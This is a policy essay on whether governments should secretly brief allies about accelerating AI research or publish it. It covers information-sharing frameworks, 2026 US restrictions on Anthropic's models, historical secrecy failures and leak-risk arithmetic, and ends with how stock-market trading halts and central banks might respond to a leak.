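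*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) offers a method for deciding what the British and American AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test AI models, should tell an international network of similar institutes. For each piece of information, an institute asks whether it might contain sensitive research or company property, and whether a leak could advance AI capabilities or harm national security. If both answers are no, the institute shares the information by default. If either is yes, it keeps the information from the network but may share it with particular trusted allies. It decides less clear cases individually.

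Thurnherr didn't consider briefings on acceleration, but most of their layers resemble something in the framework.

| Layer of the briefing | Closest category in the framework | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acceleration is occurring | Risk estimates and capability forecasts | Case by case |
| How fast it is | Forecasts, if the figure is rough; company property, if it comes from confidential data | Case by case, or trusted allies only |
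| The company and system | Test results from before a model's release | Trusted allies only |
| The technical cause | Algorithmic secrets and knowledge of the development process | Trusted allies only, if anyone |
| What the home government intends | None | Unclear |

The bare fact of acceleration belongs above the lowest tier because an official briefing would confirm what Anthropic has published, not only repeat it. Thurnherr makes a similar point about estimates of how people could misuse AI, which could give a malicious actor a reason to seek unauthorised access to a model.

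The framework helps least with information about the home government's intentions. A plan to restrict a developer isn't company property, and leaking it wouldn't make anyone's AI more capable. A leak might harm national security, but the larger danger could be that someone trades on the information, and neither of Thurnherr's questions covers market effects. A finance ministry using the framework would need to add a question about them.

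Thurnherr also warns that companies may stop volunteering information to an institute that shares too much. This would matter a lot for AI acceleration, because the home government may know only what a company chooses to report. If Anthropic thought its private figures would reach ten foreign governments, it might give the US government less precise ones. The government could prevent this by requiring companies to report, which Thurnherr notes would make their goodwill less important.

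Thurnherr expected the framework to need frequent revision because the American and British institutes might lose their privileged access. The British institute partly lost its access for a time in 2026.

### Two American restrictions in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by switching both models off for everyone. A US official confirmed the letter containing the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not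 publish it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says that Anthropic traced the order to a possible way around the safeguards that limited Fable 5's use for tasks such as finding software flaws. Anthropic called the problem narrow and complained that it had received no detailed written case.

The Five Eyes allies had no warning. International Business Times reports that their government agencies, banks and large companies lost permission to use the models overnight, though they kept access to an earlier version of Mythos. Helen Toner of Georgetown University said that barring foreign nationals was essentially the same as barring a company from further AI research. Because Washington based the rule on nationality, it excluded some of the people who understood the models best and already knew most of what a spy would want to learn.

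The restrictions lasted less than three weeks. In late June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made security commitments, and access began to return the next day (The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

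In September the White House reportedly made a narrower request. Its Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico story that Mint summarises. An American official said the government wanted to secure US systems before partners received the models. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that a British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

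The extent of Britain's lost access is unclear. Anthropic didn't give the institute Mythos 5.1, but said that nobody else outside the United States had it either. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. British ministers have never confirmed any further loss, according to *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* in The Indian Express.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request (relayed by The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models*, 2026). The next day Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He credited talks with the US government and the developers, including some at a gathering King Charles hosted in Scotland (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). Asked whether the access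 would last, he said a country using someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*).

Both restrictions covered access to models, so American officials could still tell an ally how fast AI research was moving while refusing it the model. But the ally would then have less to check the briefing against. An institute that can test a new model can at least see whether its abilities fit the claimed pace. Otherwise, it must rely on Washington's word or on older systems.

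The two episodes also suggest that Washington doesn't always give its closest allies notice of decisions about AI, even decisions that affect them directly. If the White House changed its mind, it might not keep a promise to brief them early on AI acceleration.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy often excludes people who could have found a mistake. Before the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961, the CIA planned an invasion by Cuban exiles largely without consulting its own analysts. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, asked to have his Cuba experts study the plan. Secretary of State Dean Rusk refused because so few people were allowed to know about it. The landing failed within three days, and the popular uprising that some planners had hoped for never came. The secrecy also failed to hide the preparations from Castro, because American newspapers had reported before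 the landing that exiles were training for an invasion.

A few extra experts may add little risk compared with such mistakes. Suppose five join the circle for 30 days, and each leaks at a rate of 0.01 a year. Together they raise the chance of a leak by about 0.4 percentage points. If their advice lowers the chance that the ally acts on a serious error from 20% to 10%, excluding them makes sense only if a leak would do at least about 24 times as much damage as the error. At a leak rate of 0.1 a year, they add about 4 points, and the leak would have to do about two and a half times as much damage as the error. This calculation leaves out espionage, which could be a greater risk than the experts talking if their institute had weak computer security.

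Secrecy can also prolong an exaggerated fear. In *Why policy makers should beware claims of new "arms races"*, Belfield and Ruhl (2022) warn that American leaders have raced against rivals who were far behind or weren't racing. The "missile gap" is one of the best-known examples. In the late 1950s, American intelligence projected that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. Flights by U-2 spy planes gave President Eisenhower reason to doubt this, but he wouldn't reveal what they had found, and Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960. By September 1961, analysts had used photographs from secret satellites to cut the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, still more than the roughly four actually in service.

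Even then, many people who needed the new figure didn't have access to it. Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, later recalled that his colleagues kept planning for a large Soviet force because they weren't cleared to see the satellite evidence. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles, though domestic politics and rivalry between the armed services also contributed.

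An ally's leaders could make a similar mistake about AI if they heard a frightening estimate and couldn't show it to anyone who might disagree. Outside researchers have found that the apparent speed-up at Anthropic shrinks when they include other companies' models, but a leader who had promised to consult nobody might never hear that. An ally might also dismiss a correct warning that its own experts would have believed. Secrecy did not cause every such misjudgement, though. The early missile estimates were wrong mainly because the Americans had so little evidence.

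Allies also resent being left out. Churchill told de Gaulle about the D-Day landings in France only on 4 June 1944, two days before they took place. De Gaulle was so angry that he initially refused to send most of the French liaison officers due to accompany the troops. In 2026 the former British security minister Tom Tugendhat responded to the June order by predicting that every country would ask what it needed "to achieve sovereignty". By July European governments were demanding access to the leading American models while building their own defence AI, according to *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026). An ally that discovers it was briefed a month after another may also seek more independence, and share less of its own intelligence.

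Delay is harder to notice because nobody leaks news of it or protests about it. If a government spends three weeks agreeing on reader lists and trading rules, the ally starts to prepare three weeks later, and acceleration makes each lost week more harmful. Governments could negotiate most of these rules before they have anything to reveal. They would then only need to settle what the briefing contains and who should hear it first.

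## Publishing instead of briefing in secret, and preparing for a leak

A government could avoid most of these negotiations by telling everyone at once. Nobody can leak news that is already public or trade on a private briefing, and no ally finds out later that another was told first.

The drawback of publishing is that allies get no time to prepare before the public and the rival hear the news. That time matters less here than it would with a software flaw. Microsoft warns security firms early because an attacker who reads about a flaw can use it the same day. News that AI research has doubled its pace doesn't give anyone a means of attack, and an ally can strengthen its cyber defences just as well after an announcement as before. Secrecy helps more when publicity would spoil the work, for example when two governments want to agree on a policy before either has taken a public position.

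A government could also publish the pace of AI research every month, so that a briefing between releases contained at most a few weeks' news. Suppose a sudden report that the pace had doubled would cut an industry's share prices by 10%. If the same news came out gradually over twelve monthly figures, each would cut prices by about 0.9%. Investors would lose as much in total, but knowing any one figure early would be worth little to a trader. Monthly publication would work less well if progress came in jumps, as it might when a company finishes training a much better research model. The people who compiled the figures would also see them early, though there could be far fewer of them than the officials who saw British statistics early until 2017.

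*When AI Builds AI*, published in January 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, said the evidence came almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies". Companies have published more since. Anthropic released a set of measures in September (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*), and OpenAI and Google have released data on how their staff use AI. The measures don't all agree. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than benchmark-based forecasts had predicted. A government would have to choose which measures to publish, and critics could point to the others.

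Gradual publication can take the surprise out of an announcement, as Anthropic's threshold shows. Anthropic warned in an earlier version of its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, as Zinner notes. On 6 November Cotra, who works at METR but had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded from public documents that Anthropic had already crossed it. Anthropic said so itself four days later, and then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

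But people don't always notice what a company publishes. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed in its October prospectus that it had put off training a new base model by more than a month. The press still treated it as news when Amodei announced a delay of at least six weeks on 30 November. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% that day, though index funds also had to buy them because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes.

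### Whether rivals already know

Fist and colleagues argued for publication in an August report for the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. They want AI companies to publish measures of general AI capabilities, of how well AI performs research tasks, and of how much of each company's own research AI does. They see this as a return to earlier practice. In 2020 OpenAI described the design, training and data of its GPT-3 model in detail, and in 2022 Google published detailed findings on how computing power, data and model design affect capabilities.

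Fist and colleagues think the commercial and geopolitical risks are manageable. They argue that most or all leading developers in the United States and China probably understand the industry-level measures already, so publishing them is unlikely to change the balance between companies or countries. For information about a single company's activities, they argue instead that the public interest is great enough to outweigh commercial sensitivity. They would hold back some recent breakthroughs, especially any that foreign companies don't know about. They also oppose a legal duty to publish these measures.

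If they are right about China, keeping the industry's pace secret mainly hides it from allies, legislators and investors. But they offer no direct evidence of what Chinese developers understand. The same report urges American intelligence agencies to collect more information about those developers, which suggests that Washington isn't sure either. Even if Chinese researchers know the pace, their government may not believe them until Washington confirms it. The argument is also about competition between developers and doesn't address share prices, which could still move if investors learned something every developer already knew.

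The argument for publishing is strongest for the pace of progress across the whole industry. The estimated speed-up is lower when the calculation includes other laboratories' models, and rivals are more likely to know that lower figure than Anthropic's own. The case for publishing Anthropic's figure therefore depends on the public interest, as does the case for naming the company and its system. A government could instead use substitute names for unreleased models, as METR did.

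The argument is much weaker for the technical cause, because a new research method could be the kind of breakthrough that Fist and colleagues would hold back. But withholding it could make a government's claims harder to check. McCandlish accepted that Anthropic's redactions have this effect on METR's work, according to ETV Bharat, and Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thought the assessment "is missing too much". A government could publish a table like METR's, showing which important evidence it can discuss and which it can't, although METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

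The argument doesn't apply to the home government's plans, because rival developers don't know them. If Washington announced a limit on training runs a month before it took effect, a developer could rush to finish a run before then. Washington could announce the limit on the day it took effect, but then its allies would have no more warning than they had of the June order against Anthropic.

A government could also publish the pace of AI progress and brief allies in secret only on its plans. The allies' technical experts could then discuss the pace openly, and only the people who had to respond to the plans would need the secret briefing.

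### When a secret head start is worth the risk

Suppose a secret head start gives the governments involved 10 units of benefit, an uncontrolled leak does 30 units of harm, and publishing immediately brings neither benefit nor harm. If L is the chance of a leak, a secret briefing is worth 10 − 30L on average, so it is better than publishing only if L is below one third.

At the higher assumed leak rate of 0.1 a year, a circle of 40 people has a 28% chance of a leak in 30 days. The briefing is then worth 1.6, so secrecy is slightly better. With 200 people, the chance is 81% and the briefing is worth −14.2. The largest circle that passes the test is 49 people.

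Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result for 40 people. The rule counts the whole head start even if the news leaks on the first day. If a leak wiped out the head start, the limit would fall to 25% and the briefing would fail. It would also fail if the 40 people worked in two foreign governments, each with a 5% chance of penetration, because the total risk would be 35%.

The circle of people who might leak has to include those at the company and in the home government, since publication would end the risk that they talk too. In the earlier example of 500 such people, the chance of a leak was 34% even at the lower rate, so publishing is better than briefing in secret. But a government that would otherwise tell nobody should count only the risk that the briefing adds. Telling 40 foreign officials would raise the chance of a leak from 34% to 36%, a small increase in risk for a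 head start worth 10.

Publication might also cause a market shock that better-prepared governments could have softened, or alarm a rival that a private conversation would have reassured. The news will probably come out eventually, so only harm that secrecy would prevent counts. If C is the amount of that harm, secrecy is better when L is below (10 + C)/30.

| Harm from publishing that secrecy would prevent (C) | Secrecy is better while the chance of a leak is below | Largest circle for 30 days at p = 0.1 |
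| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 33% | 49 |
| 5 | 50% | 84 |
| 15 | 83% | 217 |
| 20 | 100% | any size |

Publication may also have benefits, such as letting outside researchers find a mistake in the figures. If that were worth 5, the largest circle would fall to 22.

These values are invented, and a government would struggle to estimate its own, but it could still use the rule to see what a plan assumes. To justify briefing 200 people for a month at this leak rate, it would have to believe that the harm from publishing now would be at least 1.4 times the benefit of the head start.

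### What to settle before a leak

A government that chooses secrecy can also prepare for a leak so that it does less damage. If preparation halved the damage from 30 to 15, secrecy would be better than harmless publication as long as the chance of a leak was below two-thirds, and the largest circle would grow from 49 to 133.

The governments can start by agreeing on a public statement that the full briefing would not contradict if it leaked. In May 1960 the United States, assuming the pilot was dead, explained the loss of a U-2 spy plane over the Soviet Union with a cover story about weather research. Two days after NASA issued the story, Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union had the pilot alive. A false statement about AI acceleration could be exposed just as quickly if a newspaper had the documents, and it might mislead investors in the meantime. It would be safer for the governments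 to confirm that they had discussed the pace of AI research and decline to discuss particular systems or methods. They could also prepare a second version that gives the correct pace, in case a wrong figure leaks.

Only one person should have the authority to confirm the news, with a deputy for when that person is asleep or travelling. Otherwise several officials may each correct a different part of the story and together reveal most of the briefing. Everyone else in both governments should refuse to comment, as they would about any private meeting.

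The sender should also set a date on which it will publish even if the recipients aren't ready. Google's security researchers do this with software flaws, and normally give the maker 90 days to fix them. In January 2015 they published details of a flaw in Windows two days before Microsoft planned to release its fix, despite Microsoft's request to wait. A strict deadline can do some harm, but without one, recipients can keep asking for more time.

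Under the original rule, and assuming that publishing does no harm, a group of 40 people could keep the secret for about 37 days before the chance of a leak reached one third. A group of 200 would have about a week, which would be worthwhile only if the ally got nearly all the benefit of the head start in the first week. To make it harder for a dishonest recipient to time a trade, the sender could give only the latest possible publication date and publish earlier.

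### What trading halts can and can't do

If the news leaks while markets are open, prices may move before either government issues its statement. American exchanges stop all share trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. At 20% they close for the day. After 3:25 p.m. only the 20% limit applies. These circuit breakers stopped trading on four days in March 2020, as the Covid pandemic spread. A leak about AI might not trigger them. On the day Nvidia's shares plunged over DeepSeek, the S&P 500 fell by only about 1.5%.

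Exchanges can also pause trading in a single share. During the trading day, each share has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, usually 5% either side for the largest companies and 10% for most others. If the price reaches the edge of the band and doesn't move back within 15 seconds, trading stops for at least five minutes. The band moves with the price, so a share that falls steadily can lose 30% in an afternoon without triggering a pause.

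The Securities and Exchange Commission can order longer halts, suspending trading in a share for up to ten business days. But if it or Nasdaq stopped trading only in Anthropic, the halt would reveal which company the leak was about.

A trading halt gives investors time to read a statement, so it is most useful if the governments have one ready. A halt can't stop prices from falling when the news justifies it. American stock exchanges stayed closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the S&P 500 still fell about 5% on the day they reopened.

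A trading halt can make a fall worse if investors rush to sell before it starts. In January 2016 China began halting trading for 15 minutes when its main share index fell 5%, and closing the market for the day when it fell 7%. The index reached both limits on the first day and again three days later, when the market closed within half an hour of opening. Many analysts blamed the rule for the rush to sell, and the regulator suspended it that night.

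American trading halts also don't cover ASML's shares in Amsterdam, TSMC's in Taipei, or offshore prediction markets. Government bonds trade mainly between banks and funds, outside the stock exchanges' rules. If Nasdaq halted Anthropic alone, investors could still sell shares in its part-owners, Amazon and Google. A halt also can't undo trades made a week before the leak.

### Warning regulators and central banks

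Financial authorities could respond faster to a leak if they knew about the briefing. A market regulator could look for suspicious trades from the first day, and a central bank could prepare to lend to banks that ran short of cash. But telling them would also make a leak more likely. If the home government told three people each at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the Federal Reserve, the Bank of England and the European Central Bank, the circle of people who knew would grow from 40 to 52. The chance of a leak in 30 days would rise from 28% to 35%, which is over the one-third limit. The warning would still be worthwhile if it cut the harm from a leak from 30 to about 24 or less.

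Nasdaq's staff don't need to know in advance, because a regulator can call them when a leak appears. Telling them early would add people who work with traders every day to the group who know.

Central banks can also do much of their preparation without being told the secret. Before Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, the Bank of England scheduled extra lending to banks. On the morning after the vote, its governor, Mark Carney, said it could provide more than £250 billion. The Bank wouldn't know the date of a leak in advance, as it did with the referendum, but it could rehearse a sudden fall in AI shares as a routine exercise. With so much public argument about AI in late 2026, few people would wonder why it had chosen that subject.

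The home government could then wait to tell the heads of these institutions until shortly before it published, or until a journalist asked it to comment on a leak. Journalists often ask for comment a few hours before they publish, which would be enough time to call the regulators and get the statement ready.
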